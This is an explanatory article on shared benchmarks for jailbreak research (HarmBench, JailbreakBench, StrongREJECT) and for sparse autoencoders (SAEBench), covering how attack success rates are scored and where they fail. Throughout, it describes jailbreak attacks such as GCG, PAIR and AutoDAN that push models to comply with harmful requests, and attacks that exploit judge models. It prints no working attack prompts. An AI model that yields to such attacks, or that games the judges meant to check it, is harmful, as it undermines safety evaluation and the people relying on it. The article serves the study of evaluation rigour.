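# Shared evaluation suites for jailbreak research and sparse autoencoders: comparability and overfitting

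## Shared evaluation suites and the dispute over them

A shared evaluation suite is a published test set, scoring method and list of fixed settings that many papers can use, so that readers can compare their results. *HarmBench* and *JailbreakBench* (2024) are suites for research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite for research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are auxiliary networks trained to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person might be able to name.

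Jailbreak research and sparse autoencoder research have little in common, but both drew the complaint that each paper tended to choose its own tests, so readers could not tell which of the competing methods was better. Supporters of shared suites expect them to make scattered results comparable, so that progress can be tracked. Critics worry that researchers will optimise for a fixed score, and that gains on it may not reflect improvement outside the suite. Many participants in the dispute have in mind a decade of work on image classifiers, in which defences scored well on publication and then failed when somebody tested them properly.

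### What a jailbreak paper claims

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests. The typical jailbreak paper presents an attack, meaning some procedure for altering such requests, and claims that it gets one or more target models to comply more often than earlier attacks did. Papers on defences claim the opposite for a modified model or an added filter. Either way the evidence is an attack success rate (ASR). The authors take a list of *n* harmful requests, known as behaviours, run the attack on every one, and hand the target model's responses to a judge. A judge is whatever decides whether a response counts as a success: a program, another model or a person. If J(P, R) is 1 when the judge accepts response R to request P, and 0 when it does not, then

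$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(P_i, R_i),$$

which is the mean of the judge's verdicts over the behaviours.

According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), researchers first used attack success rate (ASR) for adversarial perturbations, changes to an input that make a neural network err. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that success is fairly easy to define for images, where the change must be small by some measure and the classifier must get the label wrong. There is no formal definition of a harmful response, so in jailbreak research the judge has to supply one. Early papers counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrases. Later ones mostly use a language model, either fine-tuned as a classifier or given written scoring instructions. The choice of judge can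 greatly change the measured ASR. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight attacks against three open-weight models, one attack had a mean ASR of 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a language model with scoring instructions.

The name is a little misleading, too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR is the share of *goals* met and not the share of attacks that work. When an attack allows several tries at each behaviour, the usual rule counts the behaviour as a success if any one of the tries passes the judge. For independent tries with a fixed chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

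$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries (*p* = 0.01). Over 90 tries, it succeeds at least once about 60% of the time, though it is no more likely to succeed on any given try.

An attack success rate (ASR) reveals little without details of how it was measured. In an invented example, Paper A reports an ASR of 80% and Paper B reports 60% against the same target model. Paper A tested 50 behaviours, allowed 20 tries at each, and counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Paper B tested 200 other behaviours, allowed one try at each, and used a language model to check whether the response gave specific and convincing help.

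Equalising the number of tries alone could easily reverse the order of the two attacks. If all of A's behaviours were equally hard and the tries were independent, 80% success after 20 tries would correspond to a chance of just under 8% on each try. On the same assumptions, B's attack, with 60% success on a single try, would succeed on nearly every behaviour within 20 tries. B would fall short of that in practice because real behaviours differ in difficulty, and some would probably resist all 20 tries.

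The judges could produce the whole gap by themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR for a single try as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose both attacks truly succeed on 60% of behaviours, and set the tries aside. If B's judge never errs, B reports 60%. If A's judge recognises every real success but also passes half the failures, A reports 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, which is 80%.

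The remaining difference is the lists of behaviours. A's list may be easier than B's, or partly harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts for which the original study had reported success rates of 31% to 52% without any attack. Of the ten prompts under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the provider's policy, seven borderline and two plainly permitted. Small lists also make the estimated success rates imprecise. A's 40 successes out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%, and B's 120 out of 200 give one of about 53% to 67%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common jailbreak test sets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and they cite papers that used only 40 or 50 of them.

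Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which a team reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack from 2023 that later papers often use as a baseline. The team used the best of 392 responses to each prompt for Generation Exploitation but a single response for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

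Two papers that use the same attack, model and judge can still report different results because of details few readers would ask about. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on one Llama model with several software settings that a researcher might choose in good faith. ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a user's request.

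### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a person who looks at those numbers one by one will mostly learn nothing. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the basic design that Karvonen and colleagues describe, an encoder multiplies the activation vector *x* by a learned matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero:

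$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E).$$

The new vector *h* is longer than *x*, often many times longer, and almost all of its entries are zero on any given input. Each entry is a latent. A decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from the few latents that are active, each one adding its own direction in proportion to its strength:

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

Training pushes down the sum of two quantities, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activity in *h*:

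$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1.$$

A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents. With all of these designs, researchers hope that a latent will correspond to something a person can name, such as text in French or the mention of a profession, so that they can identify which concepts the model is using and perhaps remove one.

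Nobody can directly check whether an SAE has found the right latents, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, or knows for certain that its activity divides into such units at all. By contrast, a jailbreak researcher who doubts a judge can at least read the response and form an opinion. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, puts the phrase "true features" in quotation marks when discussing language models and notes that the field instead uses proxy metrics, which are scores that stand in for a quality researchers cannot measure.

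The oldest proxy in the field is how accurately the SAE reconstructs *x* for a given number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues show the weakness of this proxy with a limiting case. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly by holding a separate entry for each possible activation, but it would explain nothing. Comparisons between SAE papers also have their own version of the A and B problem. Many scores rise or fall with the number of active latents whatever the design, so a new SAE can look better than an old one merely because it has a different sparsity.

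Bad measurement does cumulative damage in SAE research. According to Chanin, the field advances when someone changes the penalty or the activation function and shows a small gain on the proxies, and later researchers build on whichever variant scored best. These gains add up if the proxies rank SAEs correctly, but otherwise researchers spend their effort on changes that only look like improvements and may miss real ones.

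### What a paper is worth

Much of the argument over suites is about whether they make individual papers more valuable, and neither field has a settled measure of a paper's value. As a working definition, a paper's value depends on whether other researchers can compare its result with other results, reuse it without repeating the work, and rely on it enough to change a belief.

Paper A does badly on all of these. Its 80% can't be compared with any other result. Anyone who wants to use its attack as a baseline must rerun it on their own behaviours with their own judge, which takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG at its default settings takes 256,000 forward passes through a model for each prompt. They add that when a team saves computing time by testing on its own small subset, everyone who later wants a fair comparison has to do extra computation. Paper A also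 gives readers little reason to change their beliefs, since it shows only that the attack sometimes produces text without a refusal phrase, which few people would have doubted.

A shared suite could make results easier to compare and reuse without making them safer to rely on. If A and B both used the same 200 behaviours, the same judge and one try, a reader could rank them directly on that score. Whether the ranking reflects which attack is more dangerous, or which model is safer, would depend on what the score measures and how hard the researchers had tuned their methods to it.

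### The position papers of 2025

Beyer and colleagues make the clearest case for shared evaluation practices. They examine how prompts are chosen, attacks are run and responses are judged, and find noise or bias at each stage. They recommend using larger test sets in full, documenting software settings, comparing attacks at equal resources, and using more than one judge. They also want researchers who propose a new attack to read about 100 responses by hand to check whether the judges still work on it. With these changes, they argue, the field will produce "easily comparable results and make measurable progress".

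They also explain why the suites that already existed had not done the job. In their experience researchers avoid the shared toolboxes because these are inflexible and sometimes unreliable, and because the attempt to cover every model makes them hard to learn. Maintaining such software earns little academic credit. (This is testimony from one group and not a survey, though the group has evidently used the tools.)

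The paper gives a fair amount of space to opposing arguments, which is unusual for a position paper. One argument is that small test sets make it possible for university groups to take part, and that 50 prompts are enough to demonstrate a large effect. Another is that language may be too ambiguous for an objective measure of harm, in which case steadily improving the judges is the best anyone can do. The paper also mentions image generation, which advanced quickly while critics found fault with all its standard metrics. This example is a serious one, but it concerns the progress of a field rather than the worth of an individual paper. A field can advance through a few obvious successes even when a large share of its published comparisons are wrong.

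A month earlier, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) had approached the question through past failures in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. The two papers are not independent, since Schwinn, Xhonneux, Gidel and Günnemann co-wrote both. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues recall that researchers proposed countless defences for image classifiers and that later evaluations broke most of them, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defences were published. They attribute much of the lost decade to a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers. Yet their remedies include standardised benchmarks and community leaderboards, along with simpler and more measurable objectives.

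The critics' objection to number-chasing is mostly compatible with their proposal for a leaderboard. They object to pursuing a number "without sufficient attention to rigorous evaluations and clear evaluation criteria". On their account, researchers had tested the failed defences too weakly, and a demanding common test would have exposed the failures. They want researchers to split a vague goal into parts that can be tested this way. For example, some robustness benchmarks, including HarmBench, cover copyright. Some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text, so an overall score that includes it mixes a design choice with a failure under attack. The critics would score each kind of harm separately, and would have academics work on open models that others can examine instead of competing for the highest ASR against a commercial one. A leaderboard still directly rewards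 number-chasing, so their proposal depends on criteria good enough that a higher rank reflects a more robust model. They promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, who also co-wrote *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, sharply criticises the literature. He complains that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", after the image-recognition test on which research groups competed for years over small gains in accuracy. He objects to papers that take a known weakness, vary the method slightly and report a success rate 5% higher. He contrasts them with research on the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw. After the original account of it appeared, he argues, the contributions that mattered were fundamentally different ways to exploit it and defences against it, and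 security researchers did not write hundreds of papers on minor variants.

Rando objects to the choice of research question, so better measurement would not answer his objection. Even if the 5% gain were measured on a large shared test set, with an accurate judge and equal numbers of tries, so that others could compare it and trust it, in his view it would still teach almost nothing, because everyone already knew the model had that weakness. He also observes that people who test defences still use the original GCG and ignore its marginally improved successors. If that is right, most of those successors had little value even to the specialists they were written for.

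The final version of the post includes colleagues' replies and Rando's answers. Some said that authors are poor judges of their own impact and that reviewers should share the work of filtering. He accepted this but maintained that self-reflection helps. Others defended incremental papers because they bring people into the field and build up knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but would rather see newcomers start on more promising problems. The reply most relevant to measurement was that systems are getting harder to break. Rando agreed but disputed the reason, crediting most of the improvement to closed commercial systems with many hidden components. He says people have still broken all of these systems in one way or another.

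Rando and colleagues raise a deeper objection in their paper at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The image researchers had a narrow, well-defined task, to resist changes below a fixed size, and after ten years it remains largely unsolved. Jailbreak research has no comparably defined task. There is no natural limit on what an attacker may type and no formal account of harm, and a commercial model may change between tests. Using a language model as the judge also makes evaluation circular, because a defence that filters responses with a similar model can score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge fails. The builders of suites do not really deny the problem of definition, and *JailbreakBench* acknowledges that the field has no standardised definition of a valid jailbreak.

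Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. The two numbers must be meant to measure the same kind of quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A suite with fixed rules can largely meet the first condition, but it can fail the second even when everyone uses the same judge. In their constructed example, two models have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, the expected ASR is 46% for one and 60% for the other, and a reader would think the first model is safer.

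*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) credits HarmBench with standardising prompts and judges but notes that researchers can still choose which variant of an attack to run. Many attacks have adjustable parts, so a single success rate may describe only one favourable variant. The paper proposes reporting how success is distributed across an attack's variants.

Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had a quieter version of the same argument. Karvonen and colleagues concede that no single ideal metric exists, so their suite reports many, to reveal designs that do well on one and badly on another. Chanin audited six of the suite's evaluations. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of them to evaluate SAEs, and found the other four noisier than people in the field assume. He still calls for better benchmarks, so his position is closer to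 that of Beyer and colleagues than to Rando's.

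## How the jailbreak suites make attacks and defences comparable

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench all came out between February and April 2024. All three address the problem that papers testing jailbreaks in different ways could not be compared, but they change different parts of the evaluation. HarmBench standardises nearly the whole procedure. JailbreakBench gives attackers more freedom but asks for stored evidence of their attacks, and StrongREJECT changes how responses are scored.

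### HarmBench

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) examined ten earlier papers on automated attacks and found nine different evaluation setups. One team scored 40 behaviours by hand, while another used a language model to judge 390. Two setups used an OpenAI model as the judge without showing it a description of the behaviour the attacker wanted. The papers also mostly tested different attacks. GCG was the closest to a common reference, appearing in six of the ten papers, and three papers covered only one method each.

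The team also found that nobody had standardised how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a target model may generate in its response. When phrase matching was the judge, changing this limit alone moved the ASR by up to 30%, probably because a short response can end before any refusal phrase appears. Mazeika and colleagues set the limit at 512 tokens in HarmBench so that the ASR would stabilise.

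An evaluation in HarmBench has three steps:

1. The attack receives the list of behaviours and produces test cases for each one. A test case is the actual input that will go to the target model.
2. The target model responds to every test case with up to 512 tokens. It always picks the most probable next token, so a repeat run should give the same response.
3. A judge compares each response with the behaviour and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

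HarmBench averages these verdicts over the test cases for each behaviour, so an attack that submits ten test cases and succeeds with one scores 10% for that behaviour. Under the more common any-try rule, it would score 100%. But averaging does not account for the searching an attack does before it submits a test case. HarmBench compares the methods' scores directly, although GCG needs about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one test case against a small model, while some other methods only paste the behaviour into a ready-made text.

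HarmBench contains 510 behaviours of four types. Mazeika and colleagues reserved 100 for development (the validation set) and 410 for the reported score (the test set).

| Type of behaviour | What the request contains | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A self-contained harmful request | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Contextual | A request plus a passage of text it refers to | 20 | 80 | 100 |
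| Copyright | A request to reproduce protected text | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Multimodal | A request plus an image | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| All | | 100 | 410 | 510 |

To write these, the team had GPT-4 condense the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and then composed the behaviours by hand. They dropped or altered requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also wanted a good share of behaviours where a model's help would add something to a search engine. As a rough check, one of them spent ten minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen behaviours from three sets and tried to find the answer on Google. The search succeeded for 50% of the behaviours from AdvBench, an older and widely used set, for 55% from a set called MaliciousInstruct, and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones. (One person and 20 items per set is thin evidence, but 0 against 50% is a large difference.)

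HarmBench guards against overfitting mainly by forbidding anyone to tune an attack or defence on the test behaviours, or on behaviours that mean the same thing. It also forbids optimising against the test judge, a version of Llama 2 13B that the team fine-tuned for the suite. Several earlier attacks had used a judge inside their own search and then reported success according to that same judge, which rewards an attack for finding the judge's mistakes. For use during development, the team trained a separate validation judge from Mistral 7B on half of the same training examples. The Center for AI Safety's page *HarmBench Classifiers* offers the validation judge for download with its written scoring rules.

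On the human-labelled examples, the validation judge made 51 errors and the test judge made 41, and both were wrong on 26 of them. Mazeika and colleagues consider the judges distinct enough. But the test judge shared about half of the validation judge's errors, so an attack that learned to exploit the validation judge would keep some of its gain on the test judge. The rules also depend on trust, since the test behaviours and the test judge are public.

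Before accepting any judge, the team put it through three checks with responses that a careless judge gets wrong:

- The model first refuses and then does what the attacker asked anyway.
- The response is a harmless paragraph chosen at random.
- The response is harmful but belongs to a different behaviour.

In every check, phrase matching was right on fewer than half the examples, while HarmBench's own judge was right on at least 93%. Passing these checks is a minimum requirement, because they test three known ways a judge can be misled, and optimised attacks may reveal others.

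HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even when it does it badly, so faulty code can count. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its competence. Copyright is scored differently, so an overall HarmBench score averages two definitions of success. For copyright, the judge compares fragments of the response with the original text and requires a close match. This standard is much stricter, and success rates on copyright are far lower.

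### The first comparison, and a defence from the same team

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 target models and defences. The models date mostly from 2023, so the individual numbers are out of date, but the comparison was the first at that scale and contradicted some existing beliefs.

No attack or defence was effective in every case. AutoDAN, one of the strongest attacks on average, had an ASR of 75.0% against Zephyr 7B and 0.5% against Llama 2 7B. Within six model families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the team found no correlation between size and robustness, although earlier work had suggested that larger models were harder to attack. GCG's success rates against the three sizes of Llama 2, for example, were 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% from smallest to largest. The differences between families were much bigger, which the team took as a sign that training data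 and methods matter more than size. They noted an exception for copyright, where the largest models did worse, perhaps because small models cannot reproduce the text.

Even under one set of rules, the averages at the foot of the results table are not always comparable, because they cover different sets of models. Some attacks require access to a model's internals, so the team could run them only on open models. AutoDAN averages 52.7% and TAP-Transfer 48.3%, but TAP-Transfer's average includes eight commercial models, several of them very resistant, on which AutoDAN was not run. Over the 21 open models on which the team ran both, TAP-Transfer has the higher average, 54.4% to 52.8%. (The team's chart of the strongest attacks avoids this problem by using only open models.) The commercial results are also harder to interpret because Anthropic and Google had put filters around their models that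 outsiders could not switch off. A low rate there applies to the product as a whole and may be weak evidence about the model itself.

The same paper introduced a defence, R2D2, to show that a suite can help people develop attacks and defences together. R2D2 is a form of adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training. The team kept a pool of 180 test cases. At every training step, they used GCG to improve a few of these against the current model, then trained the model to refuse them. They also mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model stayed useful. The process took 16 hours on eight data-centre chips.

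The defence worked well against GCG, with an ASR of 5.5% compared with 69.5% for Zephyr 7B, a model built from the same base without the defence. It helped much less against TAP, an attack that works quite differently, where the ASR was 60.8% compared with 66.5% for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training against several kinds of attack may be necessary.

The choice of attacks in the suite affects how good such a defence looks. Seven of the 16 text entries are GCG, its two variants, and four older methods that the team had adapted with insights from GCG. R2D2, the defended model, has an average ASR of 2.7% on those seven and 31.4% on the other nine, while Llama 2 13B averages 11.3% and 6.1%. R2D2 therefore looks much safer than Llama 2 13B on the first group and much less safe on the second, so any overall ranking depends on how many attacks from each group the comparison includes.

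The suite's builders wrote the behaviours, trained the judge, picked the attacks and entered their own defence, R2D2. Nothing suggests that they abused this position, and they published the result that counted against it. Still, R2D2's score is weaker evidence than the same score would be for an outside group's defence, because its designers knew the test as well as anyone could. The suite's wider range of attacks was useful, because a paper that tested only against GCG would have reported only the 5.5% figure.

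### JailbreakBench

HarmBench concentrates on defences built into the model by training. It leaves out filters and other safeguards around the model because a fair test of those needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, and no fixed set of attacks can supply that. To allow for adaptive attacks, JailbreakBench standardises how to score a result but deliberately leaves the attack open, since its team expect different defences to call for different attacks.

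JailbreakBench's website requires anyone who submits an attack to the leaderboard to include its artifacts, meaning the prompts the attack produced and its settings. The repository stores these with the model's responses, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries used. Another group can then rescore the same responses with a better judge, or try the old prompts on a new model, without repeating the search for prompts. HarmBench's team had also released their attack prompts, in February 2024, but JailbreakBench requires this of every later entrant. Within two months of JailbreakBench's first release, other researchers, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, had begun to use the artifacts, the judge's instructions and the test set.

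The test set has only 100 harmful behaviours, in ten categories. The team wrote 55 of them and took 18 from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, so the two suites overlap. Each harmful behaviour has a benign partner on the same topic, used to catch defences that score well by refusing everything. The team flag any defence or model that refuses more than 90% of these benign requests. That limit is generous, given that Llama 2 with no added defence refused more than 60% of them in the team's test, while Vicuna refused 9%.

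A stated threat model sets out what an attacker may do. Entrants declare whether their attack uses the model's internals, only queries it, or reuses prompts found on another model. They may use only text, and they may not alter the system message or supply any part of the model's reply. There are no other limits on an attack's settings or prompt length. The leaderboard reports the number of queries alongside the success rate. Against Vicuna, GCG reached 80% with 256,000 queries per behaviour, and PAIR reached 69% with 34.

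Even so, the query counts are incomplete. The Prompt with RS attack reached a 90% success rate against Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries, but that count omits the work its inventors did beforehand to optimise a general template and a starting point. The team give no count for hand-written attacks or for prompts carried over from another model, because they could not see how to define one.

To test the leaderboard's first defences, the team reused prompts that each attack had found against the undefended model. One filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3% but barely changed that of Prompt with RS, which fell from 89% to 88%. The team say such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the defences. A low success rate may therefore reflect the lack of an adapted attack rather than a strong defence.

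The team chose its judge by comparing six candidates with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples, 100 of them benign. Llama-3-70B with written instructions agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time, and GPT-4 90.3%. The team chose Llama because anyone can download it and it will not change, whereas OpenAI can alter or withdraw its models. Submitted attacks and defences may not use this judge, for the same reason that HarmBench keeps its test judge separate. The team also reserves the right to read submissions and flag those that seem to have fooled the judge.

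GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B was 34.5% on HarmBench's standard behaviours but 3% on JailbreakBench's. JailbreakBench attributes its low GCG figures mainly to harder behaviours and a more cautious judge. Harder behaviours are unlikely to be the main reason for this gap, because GCG succeeded on only one (4%) of the 27 behaviours that JailbreakBench took from HarmBench and its predecessor. The remaining possible explanations are the judge, the system message, the details of the attack code and the length of the response, which JailbreakBench sets at 150 tokens by default. Against Vicuna 13B the suites differ less, but in opposite directions for different attacks. GCG scored 87.0% on HarmBench and 80% on JailbreakBench, while PAIR scored 59.0% and 69%. GCG's lead over PAIR on this model is therefore 28 percentage points on HarmBench but only 11 on JailbreakBench.

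Attack success rates (ASRs) from different suites are not comparable, so a paper has to name its suite as well as its ASR. Commercial models can also change after results are published, which no suite can prevent. The JailbreakBench team released its attack prompts, which made the results easier to check. GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models then fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches made in response.

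### StrongREJECT

The third suite came out of a failed reproduction. One attack's inventors had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and read the full responses. The model had stopped refusing, but most of its responses were too vacuous or incoherent to be of use to an attacker.

StrongREJECT therefore scores how useful a response would be. A language-model judge first decides whether the target model refused. It then rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and again for how convincing it is, and the suite rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

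$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal makes the first factor zero, so the whole score is zero. If the model complies and the judge gives the response 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, these ratings become 0.75 and 0.25, and the response scores 0.5. A model that agrees and then writes nonsense also scores 0, whereas phrase matching would have counted its response as a full success.

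This is close to the opposite of HarmBench's decision to count a clear attempt as a success. HarmBench's rule is probably better for testing whether safety training held, because a model that tries to help with a crime and fails has still not refused. Measuring how much danger an attack creates requires StrongREJECT's rule. The difference matters more because attacks often reduce a model's abilities, as Souly and colleagues found.

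They showed this with two experiments on 37 attacks. In the first, they applied the attacks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety behaviour. Dolphin complies even without an attack, so any difference in score between attacks must come from the quality of its answers. In the second, they applied the same attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both experiments, the attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in ordinary models tended to lower answer quality the most. An ASR that counts only compliance will therefore tend to overrate these attacks.

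With the graded score, most of the 37 attacks looked weak. Only two averaged above 0.5 against GPT-4o, and scores were usually well below those reported in the original papers. PAIR and an attack called PAP were among the strongest. The graded score removes empty successes but doesn't account for the number of tries. Souly and colleagues calculated that if an attacker tried every method and kept the best response to each prompt, the average would rise to 0.95 or more on all three models they tested.

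Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT's 313 prompts with the same aim. They checked that leading models refused every prompt, and that a person with an internet connection could write a good answer within an hour. Unlike HarmBench, which favours requests that a search engine cannot answer, StrongREJECT uses requests whose answers are easy to find, so that a judge can recognise a good answer and publishing the responses reveals nothing new. The suite may therefore provide little evidence about the rarer requests where a model's help would matter most. The team estimates that, at worst, 313 prompts fix an average score to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence, which is enough to guide somebody developing an attack. They advise model developers not to rely on the suite alone to measure robustness.

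StrongREJECT has two official judges. One is a set of scoring instructions for any capable language model (the paper uses GPT-4o-mini). The other is a small model, Gemma 2B, which the team trained to imitate the first judge and can run on a single chip. The software also includes the HarmBench judge, so researchers can score the same responses by both standards.

With so many options, evaluations that share a suite's name can use different settings. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a version in a public collection hosted under a UK government account, has 324 prompts, uses GPT-4o as its default judge and reports scores from 0 to 5. Its five-point ratings have a maximum of 5, so they presumably start at 1. A response that complies but says nothing useful would then score 1 out of 5, whereas the original formula gives it 0. Dividing by five would not recover the paper's score, and would give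 too high a score to the empty jailbreaks that the suite was supposed to expose.

The table sets out what the original versions of the three suites fix and what they leave to a paper's authors.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed:** test set | 510 behaviours, 410 of them for the reported score | 100 harmful behaviours and 100 benign partners | 313 prompts in six categories |
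| **Fixed:** meaning of success | A clear attempt at the behaviour; a close match to the text for copyright | A harmful response that gives specific details | A score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the response is |
| **Fixed:** judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, plus a text-matching program for copyright | Llama-3-70B with written instructions | Written instructions for a model the authors choose, or fine-tuned Gemma 2B |
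| **Fixed:** response length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default | Not part of the scoring rule |
| **Left open:** number of tries | Score averages over submitted test cases; no common limit on the search before them | One final prompt per behaviour; no limit on earlier queries | Authors decide |
| **Left open:** compute | No common budget | No budget, but the leaderboard shows queries and tokens where the team can count them | No common budget |
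| **Left open:** attack settings | Free, except for the ban on tuning to the test set | Free, but entrants must report them | Free |
| **Left open:** target model | Authors decide | Authors decide; the team suggest including Vicuna and Llama 2 | Authors decide |

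## How SAEBench scores a sparse autoencoder

Before SAEBench, most papers that proposed a new SAE relied on one kind of plot. Researchers trained several copies of their SAE at different levels of sparsity and plotted how well each copy reconstructed the language model's activations. If the curve was better than an older design's, they reported an improvement. Karvonen and colleagues kept this plot in SAEBench but considered a good curve necessary but not sufficient, so they added seven other measures. They released a beta version in December 2024 and the full suite in March 2025.

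### Reconstruction and sparsity

Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. For T tokens with activation vectors x₁ to x_T,

$$L_0=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl|\{\,i : h_i(x_t)\neq 0\,\}\bigr|.$$

A lower L0 means a sparser SAE, and most published work uses values between 20 and 200. The simplest measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error, the average over tokens of the squared error that SAE training pushes down. It treats all errors alike, whether or not the language model's output depends on them. SAEBench mainly reports a measure known as loss recovered. The software replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction partway through the computation, then measures how well the model still predicts the next token:

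$$\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}}-H_0}.$$

Each H is a cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is the loss when the activations are set to zero. If these were 2.5, 2.8 and 10.0, the score would be (2.8 − 10.0)/(2.5 − 10.0), or 0.96. A score of 1 means the replacement left the loss unchanged.

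An SAE can improve on both axes of the plot while its latents become less useful. Suppose a model represents "female name" by a direction *a* and whatever is particular to the name Lily by a direction *b*, so its activation on "Lily" is *a* + *b*. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct this activation. Another SAE could reconstruct it just as exactly with a single Lily latent that points along *a* + *b*, while its general latent stays inactive. This second SAE would have the better curve, but its general latent would mean "female name other than Lily". A researcher who used that latent to study how the model handles female names would unknowingly miss Lily.

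Researchers call this fault feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this case in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent responded to that name instead.

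Sparsity encourages two related faults. A general latent for punctuation may split completely into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, or one latent may represent "red triangle" even though the model treats colour and shape separately. Larger dictionaries have more room for all these faults, so a wider SAE can reconstruct better but be harder to interpret.

### Measures that only read the latents

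Several of SAEBench's measures use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect one labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect such a concept. The software runs labelled texts through the language model and the SAE, without switching off any latents, and averages each latent's activity over the tokens of a text. It picks the *k* latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, trains a probe on only those, and measures the probe's accuracy on held-out texts. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on *k* = 1, where the score is high only if a single latent tracks the concept. Their SAEs all did much better than a probe on a single entry of the raw activation vector, which scored 0.65. However, the SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range and did little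 to distinguish one design from another.

The team added a second version of this test, sae-probes, to the software after publishing the paper. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected its 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, to find out whether probes built on SAEs beat ordinary ones. The original test draws 35 tasks from five datasets, so the number of tasks rises from 35 to 113. The new tasks are also more varied, and some are deliberately hard, such as recognising which headlines ran on a newspaper's front page.

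Kantamneni and colleagues also read the latents at the last token instead of averaging over the text. They choose the strength of the probe's penalty by cross-validation, trying several values on held-back parts of the training data. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the package that contains these tasks, can also run them with few training examples or unbalanced classes, but recommends the normal setting for comparing SAEs. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench before auditing it, found this metric the most reliable of those he tested.

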